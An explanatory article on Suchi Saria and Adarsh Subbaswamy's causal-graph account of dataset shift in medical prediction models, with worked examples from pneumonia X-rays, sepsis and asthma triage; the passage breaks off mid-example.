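# Suchi Saria and Adarsh Subbaswamy's causal account of dataset shift in health AI

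## What is dataset shift, and what kinds do Subbaswamy and Saria distinguish?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a prediction model and the data the model is later used on. Hospitals use such models to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) or the chance that an X-ray shows pneumonia. A model learns patterns from the records of particular hospitals in particular years, and some of those patterns reflect local habits more than disease. Suchi Saria and Adarsh Subbaswamy, computer scientists who did this work at Johns Hopkins University, argue that developers can often tell in advance which patterns will hold elsewhere if they can diagram how the data arise. They made this argument to medical readers in *From Development to Deployment*, a short paper in the journal *Biostatistics* (online in November 2019, in print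 in 2020), using two cases that were already well known.

### The asthma rule and the X-ray networks

The older case dates from the mid-1990s, when a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the methods tested produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A triage tool that relied on the rule would have recommended treating asthmatic patients as outpatients, without the hospital care that had lowered their death rate.

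The project's neural networks were more accurate than its simpler models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who lived. The team still decided not to use the networks on patients, because it assumed they had also learned the asthma rule and nobody could see what else they had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable type of model on 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets, and it learned the same asthma pattern. The 46 features describing each patient did not include admission to intensive care.

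The intensive care explanation is the doctors' interpretation of the pattern, and nobody measured how much intensive care contributed to it. In a later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the doctors thought this explanation probable and also offered a second one, that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek care sooner. A new admission policy would remove the effect of intensive care, but asthmatic patients would presumably still arrive early. It is therefore unknown how much of the pattern would change with the policy.

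The X-ray case is better documented. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained image-recognition networks on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested them on new images from the same sources and from elsewhere. A network trained on Mount Sinai images scored an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on NIH images. One trained on NIH images scored 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images, but these included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a modest drop could easily have gone undetected. A third network, trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai, scored 0.931 on new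 images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

The difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals may help explain the 0.931. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly by using the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Another network told images from Mount Sinai's wards apart from those taken in its emergency department without error. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

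To test whether a pneumonia network would use such clues, the team built training sets that differed only in the gap between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the hospitals it was trained on and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore overstates the loss of diagnostic skill. The same network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so much of the fall occurred because guessing the hospital no longer helped it.

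### Drawing how the data arise

Subbaswamy and Saria describe both cases in the same terms. An *environment* is a setting that produces data, such as a hospital, a department or a time period. The *target* is the outcome the model predicts, which is death in the asthma case and pneumonia in the X-ray case. A *causal graph* is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means A directly influences B. The variables with arrows into B are B's parents, and the arrows cannot form a loop.

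Each variable in the graph has a *mechanism*, the process that generates it from its parents, written P(V | parents of V). This distribution comes from an equation, V = f(parents of V, U), where U stands for the accidental influences on V that the graph leaves out. The graph helps with dataset shift because it splits the joint distribution of all the variables into separate mechanisms, and a change of hospital may alter one mechanism and leave the others unchanged.

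For the asthma case, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, draw a graph in which asthma influences admission to intensive care and intensive care influences death. The mechanism P(intensive care | asthma) is the hospital's admission policy. The training environment consisted of patients already in hospital. The intended environment consisted of patients whom nobody had yet admitted, so that policy no longer applied, while the biology stayed as it was. Had the records included intensive care, a model could have estimated the risk of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care together, and a change of admission policy would not have upset that estimate. (At triage a doctor would have to ask for the risk under a stated plan, say treatment at home, since the decision about intensive care still lies ahead.)

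The X-ray graph is the work of Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, the formal statement of the theory in the *Journal of Causal Inference*. It has four variables: the department W, pneumonia Y, the style of the image X (its orientation and colouring) and the X-ray itself, Z. The department influences both the style and the chance of pneumonia, and pneumonia and style together shape the X-ray. The joint distribution is then

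P(W, Y, X, Z) = P(W) · P(Y | W) · P(X | W) · P(Z | X, Y).

If departments differ in equipment and protocol, the factor P(X | W) varies between environments. W is an *unobserved confounder*, a common cause of two variables that is missing from the records. Colouring therefore seems to predict pneumonia, although neither causes the other. A modeller who suspects a confounder but cannot name it can represent it with a double-headed arrow between the two variables it affects. Intensive care in the asthma case is also unrecorded, but it is not a confounder, because it lies between asthma and death instead of causing both.

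Subbaswamy and colleagues rightly call this graph "posited". Their claim that the pneumonia model had learned to depend on stylistic features goes slightly beyond the evidence. Zech and colleagues showed that networks can read such features and that they exploit differences between hospitals, but not that a pneumonia network used the colouring in particular. The example also marks only the style mechanism as liable to change, although pneumonia was far more common at some of the real hospitals than at others.

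### From treatment policy to a general theory

The work began with treatment decisions. Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, pointed out that a model trained on medical records unintentionally depends on how doctors treated the patients in those records. If doctors elsewhere treat patients differently, the model's risk scores are no longer valid there. A change in how clinicians test, treat or admit patients is a *policy shift*. Schulam and Saria took models trained under different treatment regimes, tested them on the same patients, and compared both their risk scores and their rankings of the patients. They concluded that this dependence on treatment can make ordinary training methods unreliable. Training only on untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because those patients are a selected group.

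Their remedy assumed that the records contain every common cause of treatment and outcome. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, dropped that assumption. They imagined a hospital that screens for meningitis, which can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Beta blockers also lower blood pressure. Smoking raises the risk of meningitis and causes the heart disease for which doctors prescribe beta blockers, but the records may omit smoking. Prescribing habits vary between hospitals, so the statistical link between beta blockers and meningitis varies too, even though the drug affects blood pressure the same way everywhere. The paper's method removes this unstable link and tries to keep the link between meningitis and low blood pressure.

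In December 2018 Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria posted *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, which introduced the surgery estimator, a way of predicting as if someone had set the shifting variables from outside. The paper appeared at a conference in 2019. Subbaswamy, Saria and Bryant Chen posted a first draft of the general theory in May 2019. The October 2019 version, *A Universal Hierarchy*, already contained the classification of shifts in the journal paper published on 19 May 2022. The formal theory was therefore in circulation before the clinical paper came out in *Biostatistics*.

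### Acting before the shift or after it

In the *Biostatistics* paper, Subbaswamy and Saria advise developers to name the likely shifts, test the model against them, train it with a method that offers some guarantee about them, and then monitor and maintain the model once it is running. This programme grew out of a January 2019 conference tutorial, which divided the task into preventing failures, identifying them and maintaining the system. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) wrote up the tutorial in *Tutorial*. For the X-ray model, the early steps involve asking whether new scanners or a different colour scheme would make it less accurate, whether it has learned any link between pneumonia and the choice of equipment, and how bad its errors could get.

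Most older methods for dealing with dataset shift adjust the model once data are available from the place where it will be used, often without recorded outcomes. For instance, they may give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. In 2018, Subbaswamy and Saria called these methods *reactive*. *Proactive* methods guard against expected shifts without any data from the place of use.

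Subbaswamy and Saria prefer proactive methods when developers cannot get data from the conditions a model will face. A developer who sells a model to many hospitals cannot collect data from all of them beforehand, and a hospital's practices may change after it starts using the model. Reactive methods need data from the new conditions, and by the time those data exist, the model may already have misjudged patients. Proactive methods require developers to know in advance which parts of the process are likely to change, and they do not protect against shifts that nobody expected.

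Subbaswamy and colleagues distinguish *declarative* methods, in which the user states which relationships may change, from *imperative* methods, which search datasets from several environments for patterns that hold in all of them. An imperative method doesn't require medical expertise about the causes of shift, but it needs data from many hospitals that differ in the relevant ways. Even then, the developer may not know whether the model will still work with a new make of scanner, because nobody has established how the training hospitals differed. Subbaswamy and colleagues' own methods are mostly declarative. The guarantee a declarative method gives seems more useful to a hospital that must decide whether a planned equipment change is safe, as long as the graph is right.

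### The clinical list

The *Biostatistics* paper describes shifts in clinical terms, as changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence, measurement timing, equipment and treatment patterns. A fuller list appeared in July 2021 in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, including Saria. The letter gave hospitals a checklist of fourteen questions, grouped into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour.

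Each entry in the shorter list corresponds to a mechanism in a causal graph, roughly as follows.

| Change | An example | Group in the 2021 letter | Mechanism that differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | An urban hospital takes over rural practices | Population and setting | P(age, sex and so on) |
| Prevalence | Pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai, 1.0% in Indiana | Population and setting | P(disease) |
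| Measurement timing | Hospitals order blood tests at different hours | Behaviour | P(test order given the patient's condition) |
| Equipment | Scanners that store images in inverted colours | Technology | P(image style given department) |
| Treatment patterns | Doctors differ in prescribing beta blockers to smokers | Population and setting, or behaviour | P(treatment given the patient's condition) |

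Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a study of three-year mortality in which, for 68% of laboratory tests, the time of the order predicted death better than the result did. Treatment falls into two of the letter's groups because the checklist puts new therapies under population and setting, and new habits in ordering tests under behaviour. This overlap hardly matters to a hospital committee, since the checklist is meant to help people decide what to watch and whom to warn. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives a documented case for nearly every question. In one, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital changed its record-keeping software. In another, the AUC of a model for rheumatoid arthritis fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public one.

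The letter's main example is the sepsis alert at the University of Michigan Hospital, a widely used product of the records company Epic Systems. In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, the alert began giving false alarms, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI switched it off. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the false alarms to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, and they add that the shift altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A causal graph would distinguish these two changes. If the hospital had merely received older or younger patients, the age distribution would have changed, but the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis would have stayed the same. A new virus that causes fever changes the mechanism that produces fever, so a model that treats fever as a sign of bacterial sepsis will make errors for patients of any age.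 The letter gives no data on how much each change contributed to the false alarms.

Its remedies are also more reactive than the authors' theoretical work might suggest. For most of the fourteen questions, the advice is to retrain, recalibrate or retune the model. Algorithms that are stable under shift are suggested for only two, a move to a new practice setting and a change in clinical practice. These are the cases where habits differ from site to site and a developer is most likely to know this beforehand.

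### The formal list

The 2022 paper sorts shifts by what happens to a mechanism, whatever the cause. An invented example helps to tell the kinds apart. Suppose that in one hospital the delay before a blood test, in hours, follows

delay = 4 − 2 × sepsis − 0.01 × age + noise,

where sepsis is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest.

A *mechanism shift* is any change in P(V | parents of V). If another hospital draws all blood on a fixed morning round, the delay there no longer depends on sepsis or age, so its entire equation is different. Most earlier work on proactive methods dealt with shifts of this general kind.

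A *mean shift* is much narrower. It changes only the intercept of a linear equation, V = intercept + Σ λX + U, where the sum runs over the parents X of V and each λ is the strength of one parent's influence. If a slower laboratory courier adds an hour for everybody, the intercept rises from 4 to 5, but septic patients still get their test two hours sooner than others of the same age.

An *edge-strength shift* changes the influence of one parent. The definition uses the natural direct effect, which is the average change in V when X moves from x to x′ while V's other parents keep the values they would have had under x. With R for those other parents, it is

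E[V(x′, R(x)) − V(x)],

where V(x) means the value V would have taken had X been x. In a linear equation this is just λ(x′ − x), so in the example the direct effect of sepsis is −2 hours. A hospital that has no protocol for suspected sepsis might have −0.5 instead, with the other terms unchanged.

All of these shifts can be written in one notation. Subbaswamy and colleagues mark an arrow as an *unstable edge* if its influence may differ between environments. For an edge-strength shift, they mark the affected arrow. For a mechanism shift, they mark every arrow into the variable, because together those arrows represent its mechanism. If the variable has no parents, one can add an artificial parent that represents the mechanism and mark the arrow from it. For a mean shift, they add a variable that represents the environment (an "anchor") and mark its arrow into the variable whose mean changes.

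*Label shift*, which machine-learning researchers had studied long before, is a special case. The disease causes the symptoms, and the symptoms of a given disease look the same everywhere, but its prevalence differs. In the graph Y → X, P(X | Y) stays fixed and P(Y) changes. This is a mechanism shift in the target, and since the target has no parents in this graph, the unstable edge runs into it from an artificial parent. The scheme can describe label shift, but protecting a model from it is harder, because Subbaswamy and Saria's condition for a stable prediction requires the target's own mechanism to stay the same.

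Subbaswamy and Saria set no limit on the size of a shift. Other researchers assume that the new data lie within some distance of the old, which lets a model keep more of what it has learned. Subbaswamy and colleagues argue that such limits are hard to specify, and that medical errors are too serious to justify relying on a guessed limit.

The authors acknowledge that the common notation loses some detail. A marked arrow shows that an influence may change but not how, so a mean shift and a change in the direct effect of an anchor variable look identical on the graph. This loss seems tolerable for safety, since a prediction that stays reliable under any change in a mechanism also stays reliable under a change in its intercept. But it may reduce accuracy, because a developer who knows that only the intercept will change cannot record this on the graph and may discard information that would have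 remained reliable.

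## How does a causal graph show which predictions will hold at a new hospital?

Once a developer has drawn the graph and marked its unstable edges, they can check a prediction by tracing paths. For a model that predicts a target Y from features Z, Subbaswamy and colleagues proved in 2022 that P(Y | Z) is stable if no active path from Z to Y contains an unstable edge and the mechanism that generates Y is stable. The model may use any association that does not run through an arrow whose influence might change.

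A path is a series of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It is active if it can carry a statistical association given the features the model conditions on, or takes as known. In the asthma case, the path from asthma through intensive care to death contains the unstable admission policy, and it is active while the model lacks the admission record. Conditioning on intensive care blocks the path, because asthma can't help predict admission among patients who were all admitted. Conditioning on a common cause also blocks a path. Smoking makes lung cancer and heart disease go together in the population, but not among people with identical smoking histories.

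By contrast, conditioning on a common effect, or on anything downstream of it, opens a path that was blocked before. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose ear infections and throat infections are unrelated in the population. Among the clinic's visitors, a person without an ear infection is more likely than other visitors to have a throat infection, because something else must have brought them in.

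Adding a feature can therefore make a model less stable. In an example from *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, a model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which the records omit, raises the risk of lung cancer. Doctors also prescribe aspirin to treat smokers' heart disease, more readily in some hospitals than in others. Aspirin use is then a common effect of smoking and local policy. A model that conditions on it is in effect using it as a proxy for smoking, and how well that proxy works depends on the policy. Using chest pain alone doesn't solve the problem, because aspirin relieves chest pain, which therefore also depends on smoking and the policy. If the model can only choose which features to condition on, it has to ignore both.

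The theorem's wording needs a correction because it mentions only paths that start from Z, and a shift in a variable the model leaves out can also change the prediction. For example, if a hospital sends fewer asthmatic patients to intensive care, the average death rate from pneumonia will change. A model that predicts this average for everyone uses no features, so it has no paths from Z and would satisfy the theorem as worded. The proof handles this case correctly, so its version is the one to apply. It attaches an environment marker to every variable that an unstable edge points into, and it requires that no active path lead from any marker to Y.

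The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a prediction to hold at a new hospital. An active path allows an association but doesn't guarantee one, because two influences can cancel out. The proof also assumes that the whole mechanism behind each unstable edge could change in any way, so a prediction that fails the test might still hold under a narrower shift.

Stable features need not be causes of the target. In the 2019 version of their theory, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that a variable's distribution given all its causes stays the same when any other part of the graph shifts, which is why several methods look for causes. But a symptom, which is an effect of the disease, can also be stable as long as the disease produces it in the same way everywhere.

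### The X-ray graph with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers and the X-ray graph described earlier, now with D for the department, N for pneumonia, F for the image style and X for a finding on the image, such as a white patch in the lung. The arrow from D to F is unstable.

Half of the patients are in intensive care, where 40% have pneumonia. The other half are on the ward, where 10% do. Hospital A uses style F = 1 for 90% of its intensive care patients and 10% of its ward patients, and hospital B does the reverse. At both hospitals, images in this style show the finding in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it.

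Take a patient whose image has this style and shows the finding. At A, nine in ten such images come from intensive care, so before anyone looks for the finding the chance of pneumonia is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37. Bayes' rule then gives

P(N | X = 1, F = 1) = (0.37 × 0.8) / (0.37 × 0.8 + 0.63 × 0.2) = 0.70.

At hospital B, only one in ten comes from intensive care. The starting chance is 0.13, and the same finding raises it to just 0.37. The patients and the disease are the same at both hospitals, and only the technicians' habit differs. The graph shows the problem in advance because the path F ← D → N is active and contains the unstable edge.

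If the records include the department, conditioning on it blocks that path. The risk is then 0.73 in intensive care and 0.31 on the ward, at both hospitals. If the records omit the department, no prediction based on style, the finding or both is safe. Style alone gives a risk of 0.37 at A and 0.13 at B, and the finding alone is unsafe because style influences it. The only safe prediction left by conditioning is the base rate of 0.25, which doesn't help with diagnosis because it is the same for every patient.

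Intervening does better. It asks what the risk would be if someone had set the style from outside, without regard to the department. Style then reveals nothing about the department, but the model can still use it to interpret the finding. With do(F) for "set F from outside",

P(N | X, do(F)) ∝ P(N) · P(X | N, F),

which gives (0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.57. Hospital A's records alone are enough to estimate both factors.

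| What the model uses | Risk at A | Risk at B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and style | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Finding, style and department (intensive care) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Finding, style and department (ward) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| No features | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Finding, with style set from outside | 0.57 | 0.57 |

A stable prediction is the same at every hospital, but it may not be the best calibrated at a particular one. Among patients with this style and finding, 70% have pneumonia at A and 37% at B, so the stable prediction of 57% is 13 points too low at A and 20 points too high at B. It would be exactly right at a hospital that chose the style by tossing a coin. An ordinary model trained at A predicts 70%, which is right at A but 33 points too high at B. The ordinary model is better if it will only be used at A and A's practices never change. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*,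 Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) accept that unstable relationships can be useful for prediction, but say that nobody can verify this in advance for a new site.

The 0.57 is also stable only under the shift marked in the graph. If only 20% of patients at hospital C are in intensive care, the overall pneumonia rate is 16% and the same formula gives 0.43, while the figures for each department stay at 0.73 and 0.31. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) proves more generally that when the distribution of a hidden common cause changes, a prediction from the observed features may change even if every mechanism except the one behind that common cause stays the same. The interventional prediction does hold for a fixed value of the common cause, but this is of little use to a hospital that never recorded it.

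A shift in the target's own mechanism is worse. If intensive care at C starts admitting different kinds of patients and only 20% of them have pneumonia, the risk there falls from 0.73 to 0.50, even though the scanners and the disease look the same as before. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, builds on the 2022 definition of a mechanism shift and stresses that predictions from an instrument's readings may not be stable even if the instrument responds the same way everywhere. Choi's reactive remedy uses readings from the new site, without outcomes, to work out which change in the outcomes would explain them. This is possible only if different changes in the outcomes would produce different readings.

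### What each operation deletes

The three operations in Subbaswamy and colleagues' hierarchy are conditioning, intervening and computing counterfactuals. They compare all three on one abstract graph, illustrated here with an invented medical example. The target is sepsis, and recent surgery raises its risk. As in the earlier example, the delay before a blood test depends on sepsis, here through an unstable edge. Sepsis and delay also share an unobserved confounder, such as a catheter in a vein, which can cause infection and makes drawing blood quicker. The test result depends on both sepsis and delay.

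With *conditioning* (level 1), a modeler can only choose which features to use. Using the delay brings in the unstable edge directly, and using the laboratory test result brings it in through the delay. The model therefore has to drop both features, which leaves P(sepsis | surgery).

*Intervening* (level 2) deletes every arrow into the delay. The model becomes

P(sepsis | surgery, result, do(delay)) ∝ P(sepsis | surgery) · P(result | delay, sepsis).

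The model can use the test result again, interpreting it according to the delay. But the arrow from the catheter is also gone, so the model can no longer use a quick test as a hint that the patient has a catheter, although this hint was stable. The example also qualifies a rule of thumb from Butler and colleagues, that a symptom is useless for detecting a disease if a shift affects how the disease produces it. Sepsis affects the delay through an unstable mechanism, but the delay still helps the model interpret the test result, which is another effect of sepsis.

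*Computing counterfactuals* (level 3) deletes only the unstable arrow. Instead of the actual delay, the model uses the delay the patient would have had without sepsis, which keeps the information about the catheter. In practice, working out that delay for a new patient would require knowing whether the patient has sepsis, which is what the model is meant to predict. The example therefore shows what the operation deletes, but not how to carry it out for a real patient. The X-ray graph doesn't need counterfactuals, because the unstable arrow is the only one into the style, so intervening already deletes nothing else.

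Any stable level 1 prediction has an equivalent at level 2, and any stable level 2 prediction has one at level 3. Suppose a level 1 model conditions on a variable whose mechanism shifts, and its prediction is still stable. Then no active path reaches the target through the arrows into that variable, because conditioning on the variable would have connected the target to the shift. Without such a path, observing the variable and setting it give the same prediction. Level 2 predictions have level 3 equivalents because an intervention is a counterfactual in which each variable keeps one hypothetical value throughout. So if no stable level 3 distribution exists, none exists at any level, though one may exist at level 2 or 3 when there is none at level 1.

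### What the higher levels require

A developer can always fit a level 1 model, because it is an ordinary model with fewer features. But a level 2 distribution may not be identifiable, meaning that even unlimited training data would not determine it. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients and nobody records how sick they were. The death rate among treated patients then mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of the illness, and the developer cannot separate the two using the records.

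Level 3 has the same problem and also needs assumptions about the form of the equations, because a graph only shows which variables enter them. To compute a counterfactual for one patient, an analyst infers the accidental influences on that patient from the data, changes the relevant equation, and recalculates the outcome with those influences unchanged. Even an experiment cannot settle every counterfactual question, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

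Counterfactual Normalization, Subbaswamy and Saria's 2018 method, begins with all the features and removes those with an active unstable path to the target. In their meningitis example, it first removes beta blockers, whose link to meningitis is unstable, and then blood pressure, which beta blockers influence. The method then estimates the blood pressure the patient would have had without the drug and adds this to the graph as a new variable. If the drug lowers blood pressure by 15 points (an invented figure) and a treated patient measures 95, the adjusted value is 110, which still reflects meningitis but no longer reflects the prescription.

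The subtraction is correct only if the drug lowers blood pressure by the same amount in patients with and without meningitis. More generally, Subbaswamy and Saria assume that the effects of a variable's parents add up without interacting. The method also works only when the unstable path enters the variable through a parent that the records contain. If the path leaves through one of the variable's effects, it remains in every adjusted version.

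This example doesn't need the additive assumption. The meningitis graph has the same shape as the X-ray and aspirin graphs, so intervening on the prescription gives a stable prediction from P(meningitis) · P(blood pressure | meningitis, beta blockers), whatever form the drug's effect takes. Avoiding the assumption was one advantage of the level 2 method, which came later.

### The surgery estimator's search

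That method is the surgery estimator, from *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*. Its input is a causal graph that marks the mechanisms that may differ between environments. The search works as follows.

1. Replace the unobserved variables with double-headed arrows between the variables they affect. The observed variables that the markers now point to form the set M, on which the method will intervene.
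2. List every subset W of the remaining features, including the empty one, and for each consider P(Y | W, do(M)).
3. Move features from W into the intervention wherever the graph implies that observing them and setting them come to the same thing. This turns the conditional question into an unconditional one about the joint distribution of the target and the features left in W.
4. Pass the result to the ID algorithm, an existing procedure that either rewrites an interventional distribution as a formula in the training data or reports that no such formula exists. Discard the candidates that fail.
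5. Repeat the attempt with an intervention on the target as well. Deleting more arrows sometimes makes a distribution identifiable when it was not before, and the target's effects still carry information about it.
6. Rescale each surviving formula so that its probabilities sum to one over the values of the target, measure its error on held-out data from the training environment, and return the best. If no candidate survives, report failure.

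Developers can fit the parts of the formula the search selects with any type of model, from logistic regression to a neural network. The search checks every subset of the features outside M, so each additional feature doubles the number of subsets to check. Twenty such features give more than a million subsets.

The search is proven to be sound and complete. Soundness means that any estimator it returns is stable, because intervening on all of M cuts every arrow from the markers, so nothing connects the target to the shift. Completeness means that if the search fails, no stable surgery estimator exists for that graph. This result relies on an earlier proof that the ID algorithm finds every identifiable distribution. Both theorems assume that the graph is correct, and completeness extends only to level 2. The search may therefore find nothing even when a stable counterfactual prediction exists.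 In 2022, Subbaswamy and colleagues still listed a sound and complete search for level 3 as an open problem.

The method can intervene on the target, so it also handles shifts in the target's own mechanism, where no choice of features gives a stable conditional prediction. In the X-ray example, if pneumonia rates vary too, the estimator discards P(N) and keeps only P(X | N, F). For the patient above, it returns 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80 at every hospital, as though half of all patients had pneumonia. This number measures how strongly the image indicates pneumonia. It could help rank patients, but a doctor should not read it as the patient's risk.

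### Learning invariance without a graph

Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is an imperative method, so it needs several datasets but no causal graph. It learns a representation of the inputs, a set of summary features, for which the same classifier works best in every training environment. It can work directly on pixels, whereas the graphical methods operate on named variables. In the X-ray case, somebody has to identify and record the image style before the graphical methods can protect against a change in it.

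Subbaswamy and colleagues mainly object, as they do to imperative methods in general, that users can neither tell which shifts the model is protected against nor require protection against a particular shift.

Other researchers found that the method may not find the invariance it is designed to find. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that its practical, linear form can miss natural invariances on very simple problems, and can then generalize worse than ordinary training. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, in the non-linear case, a classifier can come extremely close to the method's optimum while relying on unstable features for most inputs. Such a classifier does worse than chance in environments different enough from the training ones. These results are evidence against this way of learning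 invariance from data, but they do not rule out better ways.

Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A developer could compare the training datasets to detect which mechanisms differ, reweight the test data to imitate a further change in one of those mechanisms, and check whether the learned model's probabilities still match the outcomes. The reweighting requires knowing the direct causes of the shifting variable, so the developer would still need that part of the graph.

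## What does stability cost in accuracy?

A stable model is usually less accurate than an ordinary one at the hospital that supplied the training data, because it ignores patterns that hold there. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, rises by the square of the gap between predicted and actual risk. For patients like the one in the X-ray example, stability adds about 0.02 to the score at hospital A, which supplied the training data, but at hospital B it cuts the part of the score due to this gap from 0.11 to 0.04. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to be used at a hospital like B.

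In October 2019 Subbaswamy and colleagues examined how much accuracy stability sacrifices in a system of linear equations with normally distributed noise. They varied the strength of one unstable edge and compared a stable predictor, an ordinary regression fitted at the training strength, and an ideal predictor refitted in every environment. The stable predictor had the same error in every environment. It matched the ideal predictor where the unstable edge had no influence. The gap between them was largest where the edge was strongest, because a strong association is very informative to a predictor fitted to its current strength. The ordinary regression beat the stable predictor over a range of strengths around the training value, but its error grew rapidly outside that range.

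The team then drew future strengths from a normal distribution centred on the training value. The ordinary regression had a lower average error than the stable predictor when the standard deviation was below 3.1, but a higher worst-case error at every standard deviation they tried. They also tested a compromise that starts from the stable predictor and adds unstable features back as long as this lowers the expected error. When the standard deviation was below 3.3, the compromise had the same high worst-case error as the ordinary regression. It also requires a developer to specify how probable each future environment is, and one selling a model to unfamiliar hospitals may have little basis for that.

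### Two meanings of "optimal"

The October 2019 draft calls a stable distribution "optimal" if it deletes only the unstable edges and so keeps all the stable information. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* uses the word similarly when it proves that the surgery estimator, the level 2 method, is optimal among stable conditional and interventional predictions.

The 2022 paper uses "optimal" only to mean *minimax optimal*, or having the smallest worst-case error over all the environments considered. It calls the older idea "maximally stable". The two criteria can lead to different choices of model.

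In some graphs, keeping all the stable information does minimize worst-case error. *Preventing Failures* proves that the surgery estimator is minimax optimal under squared error if its formula reduces to an ordinary prediction from some subset of the features, or if the formula does not depend on the shifting variables. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition that a developer can check on the graph when there are no unobserved confounders and the target's mechanism is stable. The condition is that the target has no direct arrow into any variable downstream of the shifting variables it directly influences. When this holds, keeping all the stable information gives the smallest worst-case error of any stable predictor the paper considers. A blood test whose timing varies between hospitals fails this condition, because sepsis affects the delay,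 the delay affects the result, and sepsis also affects the result directly.

Liu and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, using more stable information can make the worst case worse. As an invented example, suppose 10% of patients have a disease. One scanner shows a certain finding in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and another scanner is useless. A level 2 model uses the finding from the good scanner and predicts 10% for anyone scanned on the useless one. Suppose a hospital then sends all its sick patients to the useless scanner and all its healthy patients to the good one. The model has no useful information about the sick patients and raises false alarms about some healthy ones, so its Brier score is 0.099, which is worse than the 0.090 it would get by predicting 10% for everybody.

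This also casts doubt on choosing between stable models by their error on held-out training data, as the surgery estimator does. In simulations where the condition failed, Liu and colleagues found that the feature sets ranked best by this measure tended to have the highest worst-case errors. They saw the same pattern in data on Alzheimer's disease. Their alternative method estimates each candidate's worst-case error directly, by searching for the mechanism of the shifting variables that maximizes it. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) also addresses how to estimate a classifier's worst-case performance from training data and a causal diagram.

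### The environment that is hardest to predict

In 2022, Subbaswamy and colleagues treated the minimax problem as a game. A developer picks an environment and trains the best model for it. An opponent then picks the environment where that model will do worst. For simplicity, the researchers let only one variable's mechanism shift. For classification with a bounded loss, such as the Brier score, they showed that the game has a solution, which is for the developer to train for the environment where the target is hardest to predict, even for a model fitted to that environment.

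The training data usually come from an environment other than the hardest one, so the developer has to ask what the records would have looked like if the hardest environment's mechanism had generated the shifting variable. This question is counterfactual, so the resulting predictor belongs to level 3.

A level 2 predictor also corresponds to an environment where the shifting variable takes every value equally often, whatever the values of its causes. In the X-ray example, this was the hospital that chose the image style by tossing a coin. This environment is not always the hardest one, so level 2 predictors are not minimax optimal in general.

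The paper proves this with a small example. The target Y is a fair coin. The variable W equals Y with probability a, which differs between environments. A third variable, Z, is 1 half the time when W equals Y, and always 1 when it does not. (The paper prints "Y = X" where it means Y = W. The slip probably comes from the original version of the example, in which the target is called X and the shifting variable Y.)

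If Z is 0, W must equal Y, so a model that sees both W and Z knows the answer for certain. If Z is 1, the probability that Y equals W is

(a/2) / (a/2 + 1 − a) = a / (2 − a).

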